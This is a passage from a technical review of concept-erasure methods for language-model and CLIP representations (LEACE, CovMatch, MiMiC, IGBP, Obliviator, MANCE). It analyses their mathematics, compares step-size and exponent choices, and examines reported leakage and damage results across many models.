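Suppose the edited vectors come from equal numbers of women and men, and one coordinate x is normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups but has variance 1 for women and 9 for men. Logistic regression on x does no better than chance. But a value far from zero probably belongs to a man, and the best rule is to guess "man" whenever |x| exceeds 1.57. This rule is right for 88% of the women and 60% of the men, or 74% overall (own calculation). A network needs only two hidden units to apply it, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

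LEACE hardly touches such differences. It applies one linear map P to everybody, so the difference between the class covariance matrices,

ΔΣ = Σ₁ − Σ₀,

becomes PΔΣPᵀ. For a two-valued concept P removes a single direction, and the classes can still differ in variance along all the others (own calculation).

A concept can also depend on how two properties combine. Let the first coordinate be a user's opinion, +1 or −1, and the second the opinion expressed in a chatbot's answer. Answers that agree with the user sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and answers that disagree sit at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean zero, and each coordinate has variance 1 in both. Only the covariance between the coordinates differs, +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, but the product of the two coordinates always identifies the class.

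### CovMatch

Avitan and colleagues follow LEACE with a second edit, CovMatch, that targets these differences:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of each class after LEACE, and subtract one from the other to get ΔΣ.
2. Find the eigenvectors of ΔΣ and keep the two whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.
3. Delete both directions from every vector, x′ = x − DDᵀx, where the columns of D are the two eigenvectors.

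(D also has a column for any mean difference left after LEACE, which should be close to zero.) Each eigenvalue is the variance of one class along its eigenvector minus the variance of the other, so the first direction deleted is the one along which the two variances differ most. Like SAL in the concept-scrubbing experiment, the formula doesn't subtract μ first, so it also deletes part of the average vector.

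A two-valued concept has only one mean difference, but ΔΣ can have as many nonzero eigenvalues as the representation has dimensions, and CovMatch leaves all but two of them unchanged (own calculation). Avitan and colleagues stop at two because they consider the remaining eigenvectors noise. They also say that deleting three or more directions doesn't reduce leakage further and begins to harm the control concepts, but the table they cite for this doesn't vary the number deleted.

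CovMatch ranks directions by the difference between the variances, but a probe's accuracy depends on their ratio. Suppose the variances are 100 and 90 along one direction and 9 and 1 along another. CovMatch ranks the first higher, although the best probe is right 51% of the time along the first and 74% along the second. Deleting the first also causes a displacement of 95, compared with 5 for the second. CovMatch computes ΔΣ from unwhitened vectors, and whitening them first would reverse the ranking (own calculation). The choice between principal components and whitened directions therefore also arises for second moments.

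CovMatch has a different problem in the chatbot example. The eigenvectors are the two diagonals, (1, 1) and (1, −1), so it deletes the whole plane, including both the user's opinion and the answer's. Deleting only the first coordinate would hide agreement just as completely and keep the answer's opinion intact (own calculation).

### Matching covariances by rescaling

Avitan and colleagues present CovMatch as a special case of the framework of Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*. The covariance-matching method in that paper, MiMiC, works quite differently. It leaves one class alone and maps the other onto it. To give the men's vectors the mean and covariance of the women's, it uses

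x′ = μ₁ + W(x − μ₀), with W = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2).

Singh and colleagues proved that no other affine map with this effect moves the men's vectors less. In the one-coordinate example, W is 1/3, so the men's values shrink to a third. Both groups then have variance 1, and no probe can tell them apart. The displacement is 2, compared with 5 for deleting the coordinate, and each person keeps their position within their own group (own calculation).

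But MiMiC requires a label saying whether each vector represents a man, even when the edit is applied. That suits its purpose of steering, such as pushing toxic text towards non-toxic text. Singh and colleagues point out that erasure would be the wrong tool for this, because a model that can't distinguish toxic from harmless text might write more toxic text. CovMatch applies the same edit to all vectors and needs labels only for fitting, but it deletes two directions outright and leaves the other covariance differences in place.

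Matching covariances also addresses Gonen and Goldberg's objection that gendered words still cluster after the gender direction is removed. The average squared distance from a point a to the members of class c is ‖a − μ_c‖² + tr Σ_c, where μ_c is the class mean and tr Σ_c is its total variance. If two classes share their mean and covariance, every point has the same average squared distance to both (own calculation). Singh and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for MiMiC.

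If the class covariances are equal, W is the identity and MiMiC only adds the mean difference. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) uses this fact to explain when ordinary steering vectors suffice. Even matching the full covariances guarantees that the classes are indistinguishable only if the mean and covariance determine each distribution, as they do for normal distributions. *MidSteer* (2026) describes the method as best suited to such cases.

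### Thirteen language models

Avitan and colleagues trained a new nonlinear probe after each edit, for three concepts in 13 language models. The table gives the probes' average accuracy in per cent. LEACE left some leakage, and the last column gives the share of it that CovMatch removed (own calculation).

| Concept | Majority rate | After LEACE | After LEACE and CovMatch | Leakage removed by CovMatch |
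|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 | 98% |
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 27% |
| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 48% |

After LEACE, the probe could still detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with accuracy above the majority rate in 9 of the 13 models. In Mistral-7B it was right 92.0% of the time, against a majority rate of 55.1%. After CovMatch, accuracy fell to the majority rate in 12 of the 13 models. The LEACE results contradict the main text of Avitan and colleagues' paper, which describes sycophancy as already solved by linear erasure. An appendix to the same paper uses sycophancy as the main example of a nonlinear concept.

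The claim fits INLP better. This linear method came within about a point of the majority rate for sycophancy in most models, but it can delete dozens of directions. Deleting a direction removes any difference in variance along it as well as the difference in means. Sycophancy may resemble the chatbot example because it depends on whether an answer matches the user's views. That would explain why two directions were enough, though nobody has tested this.

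For the other two concepts, the benefit of CovMatch varies greatly between models. It reduced the probe's accuracy on safety from 75.9% to the majority rate in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only from 82.5% to 81.1% in Mistral-7B. Either more than two directions matter in Mistral-7B or the classes differ in ways that covariances don't capture. The damage to control concepts was small on average, at 0.9 points for sycophancy and 1.6 for gender. In Gemma-3-12B, however, accuracy on occupation ended 8.7 points below its original level, whereas after LEACE alone, it had been 3.5 points above that level.

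### IGBP: moving vectors to a probe's boundary

An eraser can also follow a nonlinear probe directly, without specifying which moments of the distribution to match. Iterative Gradient-Based Projection (IGBP), the method of *Shielded Representations*, does this in four steps:

1. Train a neural network f to predict the target concept, with f(x) as the log-odds. At f(x) = 0 the network gives both classes a probability of 50%.
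2. For each vector, compute the gradient ∇f(x), the direction in which the score rises fastest.
3. Move the vector to where a straight-line approximation of f reaches zero, x′ = x − f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖².
4. Train a new network on the edited vectors and repeat.

If f is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere and each round is a round of INLP. If f is nonlinear, different vectors move in different directions. The networks in *Shielded Representations* are piecewise linear, so a vector lands exactly on the boundary unless it crosses into another linear piece on the way. The step length is proportional to |f(x)|, so among vectors with equally steep gradients, those that reveal the concept most clearly move furthest. Following the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss would move those vectors least, because that gradient shrinks towards zero as the probe becomes confident and correct.

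In the one-coordinate example, take f(x) = |x| − 1.57. One round moves every positive value to 1.57 and every negative value to −1.57. Only the sign of x survives, and gender can no longer be read from the coordinate. The displacement is 2.45, about half the displacement from deleting the coordinate (own calculation).

Real probes are imperfect, so the erasure is incomplete. On BERT's representations of the biographies, IGBP reduced the gender accuracy of a new two-layer network from 99.3% to 69.7%, compared with 95.8% for INLP and 98.6% for R-LACE. Occupation accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.8% with IGBP and to 75.7% with INLP. IGBP also reduced the gender gap in recognition rates from 15.6 to 9.9 points. This is a much better tradeoff than the linear methods achieved, but roughly 16 points of leakage remain.

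Some of what remains may be left deliberately. IGBP stops once a new probe comes within two points of the majority rate, or earlier if accuracy on the main task drops below 98% of its original value. Stopping early protects the task but leaves more of the concept in place. When Avitan and colleagues applied IGBP to their three concepts with a damage limit of one point, it left 9.5 points on average, about half as much as LEACE. IGBP also slows a deployed model, because each new input has to pass through the whole sequence of trained probes.

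### Obliviator: minimising statistical dependence

IGBP protects against one probe at a time. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) aim for statistical independence, which would defeat every probe. They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). SAL uses the covariance between the labels and the coordinates of x, and HSIC extends this to nonlinear functions of x. In the one-coordinate example, the covariance of x with gender is zero, but the covariance of x² with gender is −2 (own calculation).

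The extension relies on a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two vectors are and thereby specifies a large family of functions. From n examples, the estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) tr(KHLH),

where K contains the similarity of every pair of vectors, L the similarity of every pair of labels, and H subtracts the averages. It is large when similar vectors tend to have similar labels. For a suitable kernel, the true value is zero exactly when the vectors and labels are independent.

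Earlier kernel methods performed a linear erasure in the space of these functions. Akbari and colleagues object that this stops only probes that are linear in that space, so another nonlinear probe can still succeed. Obliviator instead repeats two steps:

1. Train a neural network, the encoder, to produce new vectors with a low HSIC with the target concept and a high HSIC with the original vectors, with the current ones and, if labels are available, with the control concept.
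2. Among functions of the encoder's output that have zero covariance with the target concept in the chosen kernel space, find those that covary most with the information worth keeping. The values of these functions become the coordinates for the next round.

The second step is an eigenvalue problem. It makes useful information more prominent, so that the next encoder is less likely to discard it.

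Akbari and colleagues measure how much erasure damages the control concept by plotting accuracy on that concept against leakage after every round, until the most accurate of several nonlinear probes is close to the majority rate. With a version of BERT fine-tuned for the task, the best competing method left probe accuracy 12 to 14 points above that rate on three datasets. Obliviator reached the rate, but the damage depended on the representations and on whether labels for the control concept were available. On tweets, erasing the author's race reduced sentiment accuracy little when the eraser could use sentiment labels, and noticeably more when it had none and BERT was not fine-tuned. On the biographies, erasing gender reduced occupation accuracy less with representations from Llama and DeepSeek than with BERT's. With DeepSeek and occupation labels, occupation accuracy fell only mildly by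 the time gender was hidden.

Akbari and colleagues infer that the loss of accuracy reflects how a particular model entangles two concepts, and not necessarily a link between them in the world. This can be only part of the explanation, because a correlation in the data also limits accuracy. When they varied the imbalance between race and sentiment in the tweets, as Shao and colleagues had done, the loss grew with the imbalance. They attribute this to a biased estimate of HSIC. But with an 80/20 split, the correlation between race and sentiment is 0.6, so by the earlier bound of 1 − r/2, vectors independent of race can't give more than 70% accuracy on sentiment in data with the same imbalance (own calculation).

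Obliviator also erased less when other researchers tested it. Avitan and colleagues found that it left 15.4 points of gender leakage in Llama-3.2-1B, even with a damage limit of ten points, although Akbari and colleagues had reported complete erasure on the instruction-tuned version of that model. The two teams prepared the representations differently, and Obliviator has several weights to tune, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

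The eigenvalue step keeps only the functions whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold, and the number of functions kept determines the length of the new vector. BERT's next layer takes 768 numbers, so a vector of 100 won't fit. Avitan and colleagues note that one can still train probes on the output but can't insert the edited vectors into the model as they are. Even an output of the right length wouldn't work, because its coordinates are values of newly chosen functions rather than the coordinates the next layer was trained on. One could train another network to translate the output back into BERT's coordinates. If the output is independent of gender, a translation that uses only the output can't reintroduce gender information (own calculation), but it also can't restore anything else that Obliviator has discarded.

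## Confining updates to local principal directions: MANCE

MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure), a method by Avitan and colleagues, updates each vector along a probe's gradient, as IGBP does, but limits the directions in which the vector can move. It finds the natural representations closest to the vector, identifies the directions in which they vary most, and discards the part of the update outside those directions. Unlike Obliviator, it keeps the original coordinates.

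### The Manifold Constraint Hypothesis

Avitan and colleagues base MANCE on the assumption that the representations of natural inputs lie on a manifold ℳ, a possibly curved surface with fewer than d dimensions, much as the Earth's surface is two-dimensional although it sits in three-dimensional space. An edit respects the constraint if the edited vector still lies on ℳ. The Manifold Constraint Hypothesis is that, among edits with the same effect on the target concept, those that respect the constraint preserve other concepts better. The constraint is defined by the true manifold, so a method that estimates the manifold poorly could fail without refuting the hypothesis.

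One reason to expect the hypothesis to hold is that a model's later layers learned only from natural vectors, so their behavior on other vectors is hard to predict. *Why Steering Works* (2026) similarly assumes that a language model becomes less capable as a steering vector pushes its activations out of the region where training has concentrated them.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides some evidence from questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" The experimenters moved activations from the average for one day to the average for another, such as from Tuesday to Friday, through 50 intermediate points, once in a straight line and once along a curve fitted to the activations. Along the curve, the model's output probabilities stayed close to those it produces for ordinary questions, while along the straight line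 they moved far away. But the goal here was to change a concept in a natural way, and an eraser also has to leave other concepts alone.

Staying on the manifold can also do harm. Suppose that all natural representations lie on the line x₂ = x₁, where the first coordinate encodes gender and the second encodes seniority. Every move along the line changes both, so changing gender alone requires leaving it. The hypothesis can therefore hold only where leaving the manifold does more harm than changing correlated concepts together. And if women's and men's representations lie on separate pieces of the manifold, short steps along those pieces never bring them together.

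### How many dimensions do natural representations fill?

Avitan and colleagues check their premise with TwoNN, which estimates the number of dimensions from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly over a D-dimensional surface, the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds m with probability m^(−D). The median ratio is therefore about 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.002 in 400 (own calculation).

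Avitan and colleagues estimated between 34 and 53 dimensions for the sycophancy texts at the three layers they tested, and they cite this figure in support of the premise. For the biographies, they estimated between 365 and 461. In a model such as Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose vectors have 896 coordinates, 461 dimensions would be about half the space, so confining an update to them would not restrict it much. A gradient in a random direction would keep about 72% of its length, compared with 10% if the surface had 50 dimensions out of 5,376 (own calculation). Avitan and colleagues expect the advantage of confinement to shrink as the number of dimensions approaches d.

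They also measured the angle between a single concept direction for the whole dataset and the concept directions around individual texts. It averaged 77 to 83 degrees for sycophancy and 52 to 56 degrees for gender. They take the larger angles as a sign that a single direction summarises sycophancy poorly. However, two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so noisy estimates of the local directions would also produce large angles.

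Other evidence counts against the strict form of the premise. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) ran a statistical test around individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input. The test rejected the manifold hypothesis for many tokens, including "Georgia" and "Vladimir", with rejections in Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Token embeddings are the vectors that enter a model, whereas MANCE edits vectors halfway through it, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But MANCE uses the same number of dimensions for all texts, relying on the fact that a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. If the local dimension varies, that number will be too small for some texts and too large for others.

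### The algorithm

MANCE begins with the unedited representations and labels for a two-valued target concept. It then runs for 60 rounds:

1. In the first round and every eighth round after that, train a neural network f from scratch to predict the target concept from the current vectors.
2. For each vector x, find its k nearest neighbours x₁, …, x_k among the unedited representations, and compute their mean x̄.
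3. Put the differences xⱼ − x̄ into the rows of a k × d matrix S, and compute its singular value decomposition, S = L diag(σ₁, σ₂, …) Vᵀ. The columns b₁, b₂, … of V are the principal components of the neighbourhood, and σ_ℓ²/k is the neighbours' variance along b_ℓ.
4. Keep the first r of these directions as the columns of a matrix B. Their span is the estimated tangent space, the flat subspace that best fits the manifold near x.
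5. Scale the probe's gradient to length 1, g = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, and compute its coordinates in the tangent space, c = Bᵀg.
6. Weight each coordinate by a power of its singular value, q = Σ_ℓ σ_ℓ^α c_ℓ b_ℓ, and scale the result to length 1, u = q/‖q‖.
7. Move the vector to x′ = x − λ(u·x)u, with λ = min(64, 0.1R/|u·x|), where R is the average distance from x to its k neighbours.

The number of directions is

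r = max(8, ⌈TwoNN⌉),

which Avitan and colleagues compute once from the unedited vectors and then leave fixed. The minimum of 8 is a safeguard, because TwoNN can return values as low as 1 to 3 on small or noisy datasets. They use α = 1 throughout, and they keep all these settings the same for every model and concept.

A new probe is necessary because an edit removes the evidence that was easiest for the old probe to use, and a new one may detect what remains. MANCE trains eight probes over 60 rounds (own calculation).

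MANCE always takes the neighbours from the unedited data, even after x has moved. If it used edited neighbours, all the vectors could drift away from the manifold together, and the tangent spaces estimated from them would shift too.

Avitan and colleagues don't report the number of neighbours, k, which affects how local the method is. The rows of S add up to zero, so S has at most k − 1 nonzero singular values, and a tangent space with r directions requires at least r + 1 neighbours. If r is between 365 and 461 for the biographies, each neighbourhood must contain more than 5% of the 7,200 training texts (own calculation). A flat subspace fitted to so many texts may miss fine curvature. If k is smaller than r + 1, then k limits the number of directions in the tangent space and the TwoNN estimate has no effect.

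### The size and sign of a step

The cap in step 7 limits each move to a tenth of the distance to the neighbours. Avitan and colleagues give two reasons for basing the limit on local distance. First, a fixed λ would move the vectors of a large model such as Gemma-3-27B much further than those of Qwen2.5-0.5B, while a fraction of the local distance adjusts to each model's scale. Second, within one dataset, the cap allows longer steps where natural vectors are sparse and shorter ones where they are dense.

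The cap limits the length of each step but not the total distance, so sixty steps in roughly the same direction can take a vector about six neighbourhood radii from where it started (own calculation). Each step also follows a flat approximation, so on a curved manifold it ends slightly outside. For example, on a circle of radius 1 where the neighbours are 0.5 away on average, each step has length 0.05. If every step is perpendicular to the line from the centre, it adds 0.0025 to the squared distance from the centre, and after 60 steps the vector is 7% outside the circle (own calculation). MANCE constrains the direction of each step but never returns the vector to the manifold, even though the hypothesis concerns the position of the edited vector.

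Avitan and colleagues describe the update as reducing the part of x that lies along u. The new component is

u·x′ = (1 − λ)(u·x),

which is smaller in size than the old one only if λ is between 0 and 2 (own calculation). In their experiments on text, λ averaged 29.3, and in a typical setting about nine tenths of the values were above 14. With λ = 29.3, the component changes sign and becomes 28 times as large. The vector was almost perpendicular to u before the step, and the step pushes it through the hyperplane u·x = 0 to nearly the full distance allowed on the other side. The usual update is therefore a step of fixed length rather than the partial removal of a component.

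The sign of u·x determines which way the vector moves along u. To first order, the probe's score falls if u·x is positive and rises if it is negative, whatever the probe currently predicts (own calculation). IGBP instead uses the probe's score to move each vector to the boundary, which is at 1.57 or −1.57 in the earlier one-coordinate example. MANCE would move every vector in that example towards zero, including those between −1.57 and 1.57, which the probe already classifies as women's. If a woman's representation has a high score for "female" but a negative u·x, a step makes the current probe more confident that she is female, and only later rounds can correct this.

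Step 6 also removes a safeguard that Avitan and colleagues attribute to the method. The projected gradient Bc has a length of at most 1 and is short when the gradient points mostly out of the tangent space, which they say automatically weakens the update. But MANCE then rescales q to length 1, so the length of Bc no longer affects the length of the step. Unless the limit of 64 on λ applies, a vector moves by 0.1R whether the tangent space contains all of the gradient or 1% of it (own calculation). In the 1% case, most of the move can do little to reduce the probe's score, but it may still damage other concepts.

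### MANCE+ and MANCE++

Avitan and colleagues also run MANCE after other erasers. MANCE+ applies LEACE first, and MANCE++ applies LEACE and then CovMatch, which deletes the two directions in which the classes' variances differ most. These first steps are meant to remove differences in means and variances with a formula, so that MANCE's iterative updates only have to remove what remains.

LEACE and CovMatch don't confine their updates to a local tangent space, so neither does MANCE++ as a whole. Under a strict reading of the hypothesis, these first edits probably do avoidable damage, unless they happen to move vectors along the manifold. They delete at most three directions out of 768 or more, which Avitan and colleagues consider negligible. But the number of deleted directions is a poor measure of the damage, because a single direction can contain much of the variance.

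Because LEACE runs first, linear guardedness also doesn't generally survive the later rounds (own calculation). LEACE makes the class means equal, but MANCE then moves each vector by a different amount in a different direction, and nothing in its formula keeps the means equal. A newly trained probe would detect a large difference between the means, but the final guarantee is empirical. Running LEACE again at the end would restore linear guardedness on the fitting data, but would add another unconfined edit.

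### Cost

The computation is heavy because every vector needs its own neighbours and its own singular value decomposition in every round. For 7,200 training texts, 60 rounds require 432,000 decompositions (own calculation). Avitan and colleagues timed the methods erasing gender from Qwen2.5-1.5B representations, using one NVIDIA B200 graphics processor and eight processor cores.

| Method | Time in seconds |
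|---|---|
| LEACE | 3.7 |
| LEACE and CovMatch | 7.3 |
| IGBP | 20.3 |
| Obliviator | 23.6 |
| INLP | 286.9 |
| MANCE | 458.8 |
| MANCE+ | 470.5 |
| MANCE++ | 474.9 |

The decompositions take about half of MANCE's running time, and another 40% is spent moving data between processors and doing arithmetic outside the graphics processor. Avitan and colleagues expect a better implementation to be several times faster.

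Eight minutes is short for a research experiment, but a deployed eraser also has to process new inputs. The paper's appendix on compute says the eight minutes are spent only once and don't affect later use, but its limitations section says each new input requires another search for neighbours among the natural representations. The second account follows from the algorithm, because a new biography has to pass through the 60 rounds with the stored probes. The operator also has to keep the natural representations, which still contain the target concept. LEACE needs only one matrix and one constant vector to process a new input.

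### What the exponent α does

The exponent α determines how the update divides its length among the tangent directions. At α = 0 the update follows the projected gradient. A positive α shifts it towards directions in which the neighbours vary a lot, and a negative α shifts it towards those in which they hardly vary.

Suppose there are three tangent directions, with singular values σ = (4, 2, 1) and gradient coordinates c = (0.2, 0.4, 0.8). The probe is most sensitive to the third direction, in which the neighbours vary least. The squared coordinates add up to 0.84, so 16% of the squared gradient lies outside the tangent space and plays no part. The first-order effect of a step is the rate at which the probe's score changes per unit of length, as a fraction of the gradient's length:

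g·u = Σ σ_ℓ^α c_ℓ² / √(Σ σ_ℓ^(2α) c_ℓ²).

The table shows this effect for four exponents. The last column gives the step length after dividing the movement along each direction by that direction's singular value, so a step counts as long if it is large compared with the local spread (own calculations).

| α | Step before rescaling | Third direction's share of the squared step | Effect per unit of ordinary length | Effect per unit of scaled length |
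|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0.05, 0.2, 0.8) | 94% | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 0 | (0.2, 0.4, 0.8) | 76% | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | 33% | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| 2 | (3.2, 1.6, 0.8) | 5% | 0.52 | 1.39 |

The best exponent depends on how one measures the length of a step. Let t be the coordinates of a step in the tangent space, so that its first-order effect is c·t. If ordinary length is limited to ‖t‖ ≤ 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives c·t ≤ ‖c‖, with equality when t = c/‖c‖. The steepest step is therefore along the projected gradient, which corresponds to α = 0.

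If the limit is on scaled length instead, Σ t_ℓ²/σ_ℓ² ≤ 1, substituting t_ℓ = σ_ℓ y_ℓ turns the limit into ‖y‖ ≤ 1 and the effect into Σ σ_ℓ c_ℓ y_ℓ. The best y_ℓ is then proportional to σ_ℓ c_ℓ and the best t_ℓ to σ_ℓ² c_ℓ, which is the case α = 2. Both cases follow from a general rule in optimisation. If a positive definite matrix M defines the squared length tᵀMt, a function decreases fastest along −M⁻¹ times its gradient. *Manifold constrained steepest descent for smooth and closed-set optimization* (2026) states this rule for any ellipsoidal norm, and *Quasi-Newton method of Optimization is proved to be a steepest descent method* (2024) proves it with the same inequality.

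The choice α = 2 has a precedent outside concept erasure. *Ensemble gradient for learning turbulence models from indirect observations* (2021) multiplies a gradient by the covariance matrix of the quantities it adjusts, which makes the updates smoother. By the rule above, the resulting update is the steepest step when length is measured with the inverse of that covariance.

What about α = 1? It is steepest if one divides each squared movement by the standard deviation instead of the variance, Σ t_ℓ²/σ_ℓ ≤ 1 (own calculation). This limit has no obvious geometric meaning, so α = 1 is best regarded as a heuristic between the other two. It is a well-balanced one. Under either limit it achieves the same fraction of the greatest possible effect,

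Σ σ_ℓ c_ℓ² / √(Σ c_ℓ² · Σ σ_ℓ² c_ℓ²),

which is 88.2% in the example. A direction chosen to do as well as possible under both limits at once would achieve only slightly more, 88.6% (own calculation).

MANCE caps the ordinary length of a step. Under that cap, α = 0 would lower the current probe's score fastest, and α = 1 loses 12% of the effect in the example. Avitan and colleagues argue that this loss is worthwhile because the flat approximation is most reliable in directions where the neighbours are spread out, and a step in a thin direction leaves the manifold most easily. They are wary of α = 2 because it may suppress thin directions so strongly that evidence about the target concept remains there.

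### Probe gradients and class means

A fast fall in the current probe's score is a poor guide to what a new probe will find. INLP had this problem, and the exponent α affects it directly. Replace MANCE's neural network with a least-squares classifier, treat the whole centred dataset as one neighbourhood, keep all directions and set λ = 1. The gradient is then parallel to Σ⁻¹δ, and the weighting multiplies it by Σ^(α/2), so the removal direction is

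u ∝ Σ^(α/2 − 1) δ.

In this special case, α = 0 gives one round of INLP and α = 2 gives mean projection (own calculation). The table applies the formula to the earlier example with Σ = diag(9, 1) and δ = (2, 1). The probe accuracies are again for normally distributed classes with equal covariance matrices (own calculations).

| α | Removal direction | Displacement | Share of squared mean difference left | Accuracy of the best linear probe |
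|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2/9, 1) | 1.38 | 60% | 62% |
| 1 | (2/3, 1) | 3.46 | 25% | 59% |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 7.40 | 0% | 50% |

Only α = 2 makes the class means equal. At α = 1 the displacement equals LEACE's, but a quarter of the squared mean difference remains. The comparison suggests that a positive exponent could help MANCE erase the concept as well as protect other information, because it turns the probe's gradient back towards the difference between the classes. The comparison doesn't establish this for the full method, which uses nonlinear probes and much shorter steps that vary between texts.

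### Whitening the step

Avitan and colleagues consider whitening, which they express as α = −1, but reject it. They argue that it would make all directions count equally, dilute the evidence about the target concept and give every tangent direction an equal share of the step.

The example does not support the claim about equal shares. Whitening equalises the variances of the data but not the coordinates of the gradient, and at α = −1 the three directions receive 0.4%, 6% and 94% of the squared step. They receive equal shares at α = 1, but only because the gradient coordinates happen to be inversely proportional to the singular values (own calculation).

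Their other argument, that thin directions lead away from the manifold, is a better reason to avoid α = −1. This exponent puts nearly the whole step into the direction in which the neighbours vary least, and it affects the probe less than α = 0 does under either measure of length. Whitening the data, taking the steepest step there and converting the result back gives α = 2, not α = −1. Of the four exponents, α = 2 favours high-variance directions most strongly. The gradient in whitened coordinates is Σ^(1/2)g, and converting the step back multiplies it by Σ^(1/2) again, which gives Σg (own calculation).

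The objection does not apply to LEACE, which whitens only the readout and still moves vectors along δ. MANCE has no separate readout. It uses u to choose the direction of the step and u·x to choose its sign and sometimes its length. A version with one direction for reading the concept and another for moving the vector could take its reading from the probe's score, as IGBP does, and still move the vector within the tangent space.

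COAST, the steering method of Nguyen and colleagues, makes the opposite assumption to MANCE about where a representation can move safely. It treats movement along high-variance directions as more harmful than movement along low-variance ones. Under that assumption, the steepest step has α = −2, which would put 98% of the squared step into the third direction of the example (own calculation). Varying α with everything else fixed could test these assumptions for erasure, but Avitan and colleagues ran MANCE only at α = 1.

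## Does confining activation edits improve selectivity?

MANCE++ leaves less of the target concept than earlier erasers do at most levels of damage. It is harder to tell whether this is because it confines its edits to local tangent spaces, since the only unconfined version Avitan and colleagues tested also takes steps of a very different length.

### The 119 settings

Avitan and colleagues tested 39 settings with text and 80 with photographs. The text settings pair each of three concepts with each of 13 language models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma-2, Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Mistral families. The vectors come from each model's middle layer. The control concept is occupation for gender, helpfulness for safety, and the preferred answer for sycophancy.

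The photographs come from CelebA. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, turns each photograph into a vector. Each of the 40 attributes is the target concept twice, once with the most correlated controls and once with the least correlated.

### Results on text

The table gives the results for text when control accuracy may fall by at most one point or at most five. Leakage is the average in percentage points over the covered settings, and "at chance" means leakage within half a point of zero. AmbCE++ is the unconfined version of MANCE++.

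| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | Settings covered | At chance | Leakage, 5-point limit | Settings covered | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 5 | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| LEACE and CovMatch | 9.6 | 30 | 12 | 8.9 | 38 | 16 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 38 | 7 | 13.7 | 39 | 8 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 37 | 4 | 9.4 | 38 | 4 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 39 | 13 | 4.0 | 39 | 13 |
| AmbCE++ | 5.7 | 20 | 7 | 10.0 | 32 | 11 |
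| MANCE | 5.3 | 35 | 13 | 1.8 | 39 | 24 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 38 | 23 | 0.7 | 39 | 29 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 | 19 | 0.0 | 38 | 34 |

MANCE++ does best under the five-point limit. Under the one-point limit, MANCE+ looks better because it covers five more settings with slightly less leakage. The two methods differ in their use of CovMatch, and LEACE and CovMatch together already cause more than one point of damage in nine settings.

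Running MANCE after another eraser also reduced leakage. Within the one-point limit, average leakage fell from 19.1 to 1.5 points when MANCE followed LEACE, from 15.2 to 1.8 when it followed INLP, and from 11.5 to 1.6 when it followed IGBP. MANCE therefore removes information that the other methods miss, but these comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of confinement, because 60 more rounds of nonlinear erasure would probably have removed some of that information even without confining the edits.

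Only gender provides a demanding test of selectivity. For sycophancy, LEACE and CovMatch leave almost nothing for MANCE to remove, and for safety, the control concept probably can't reveal damage. Occupation, the control for gender, is more informative. Under the five-point limit, MANCE++ reduced gender accuracy to chance in 12 of 13 models, while occupation accuracy fell by only 1.4 points on average. Obliviator did not reduce gender accuracy to chance in any model under the same limit.

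MANCE++ does less well when occupation accuracy may fall by only one point. Under that limit, it left 21.5 points of gender leakage in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas IGBP, which doesn't confine its steps, left 4.1. In Qwen2.5-0.5B the figures were 7.6 and 5.4. In Mistral-7B, no MANCE++ edit met the limit, while one IGBP edit did and left 8.1 points. When the limit was three points, MANCE++ left less leakage than IGBP in all three models. So an edit can be fairly selective without being confined, and an unconfined method sometimes does better when little damage is acceptable.

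### How far to trust the averages

The paper's results are slightly inconsistent, but not enough to change the ranking much. Under the one-point limit, MANCE++ leaves 1.7, 1.6 or 1.4 points depending on the table, and AmbCE++ leaves 5.7 or 7.3. MANCE without preparation leaves 4.5 points on 37 settings in one table and 5.3 on 35 in another. Some of the differences could arise because one table averages absolute values while the others let negative leakage cancel positive leakage, but that doesn't explain why the tables cover different numbers of settings. According to the text, MANCE++ also brings gender to chance in 3 of 13 models under the one-point limit, but the per-setting results show at least four.

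Selecting the best round on the test data could matter more. With 2,400 test texts, the standard error of an accuracy near 55% is about one point. If an eraser's true leakage were 2 points in every round and the errors were independent between rounds, its measured leakage would fall within half a point of zero in at least one of 60 rounds 98% of the time (own calculation). The real bias is smaller because every round uses the same texts, so the errors are correlated. LEACE has only one result, so it gains nothing from the selection. AmbCE++ gets as many rounds as MANCE++, so selection is a weaker objection to comparing those two.

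A different kind of classifier from the probes that guide MANCE might also recover more of the concept. It would allow a fairer comparison between MANCE and Obliviator, which doesn't follow a probe's gradient.

### Results on photographs

For CelebA, the choice of controls changes the results considerably. This table uses the one-point limit.

| Method | Leakage, weakly correlated controls | Attributes covered | At chance | Leakage, strongly correlated controls | Attributes covered | At chance |
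|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 6.6 | 39 | 15 | 3.9 | 20 | 11 |
| INLP | 5.5 | 40 | 26 | 5.8 | 40 | 26 |
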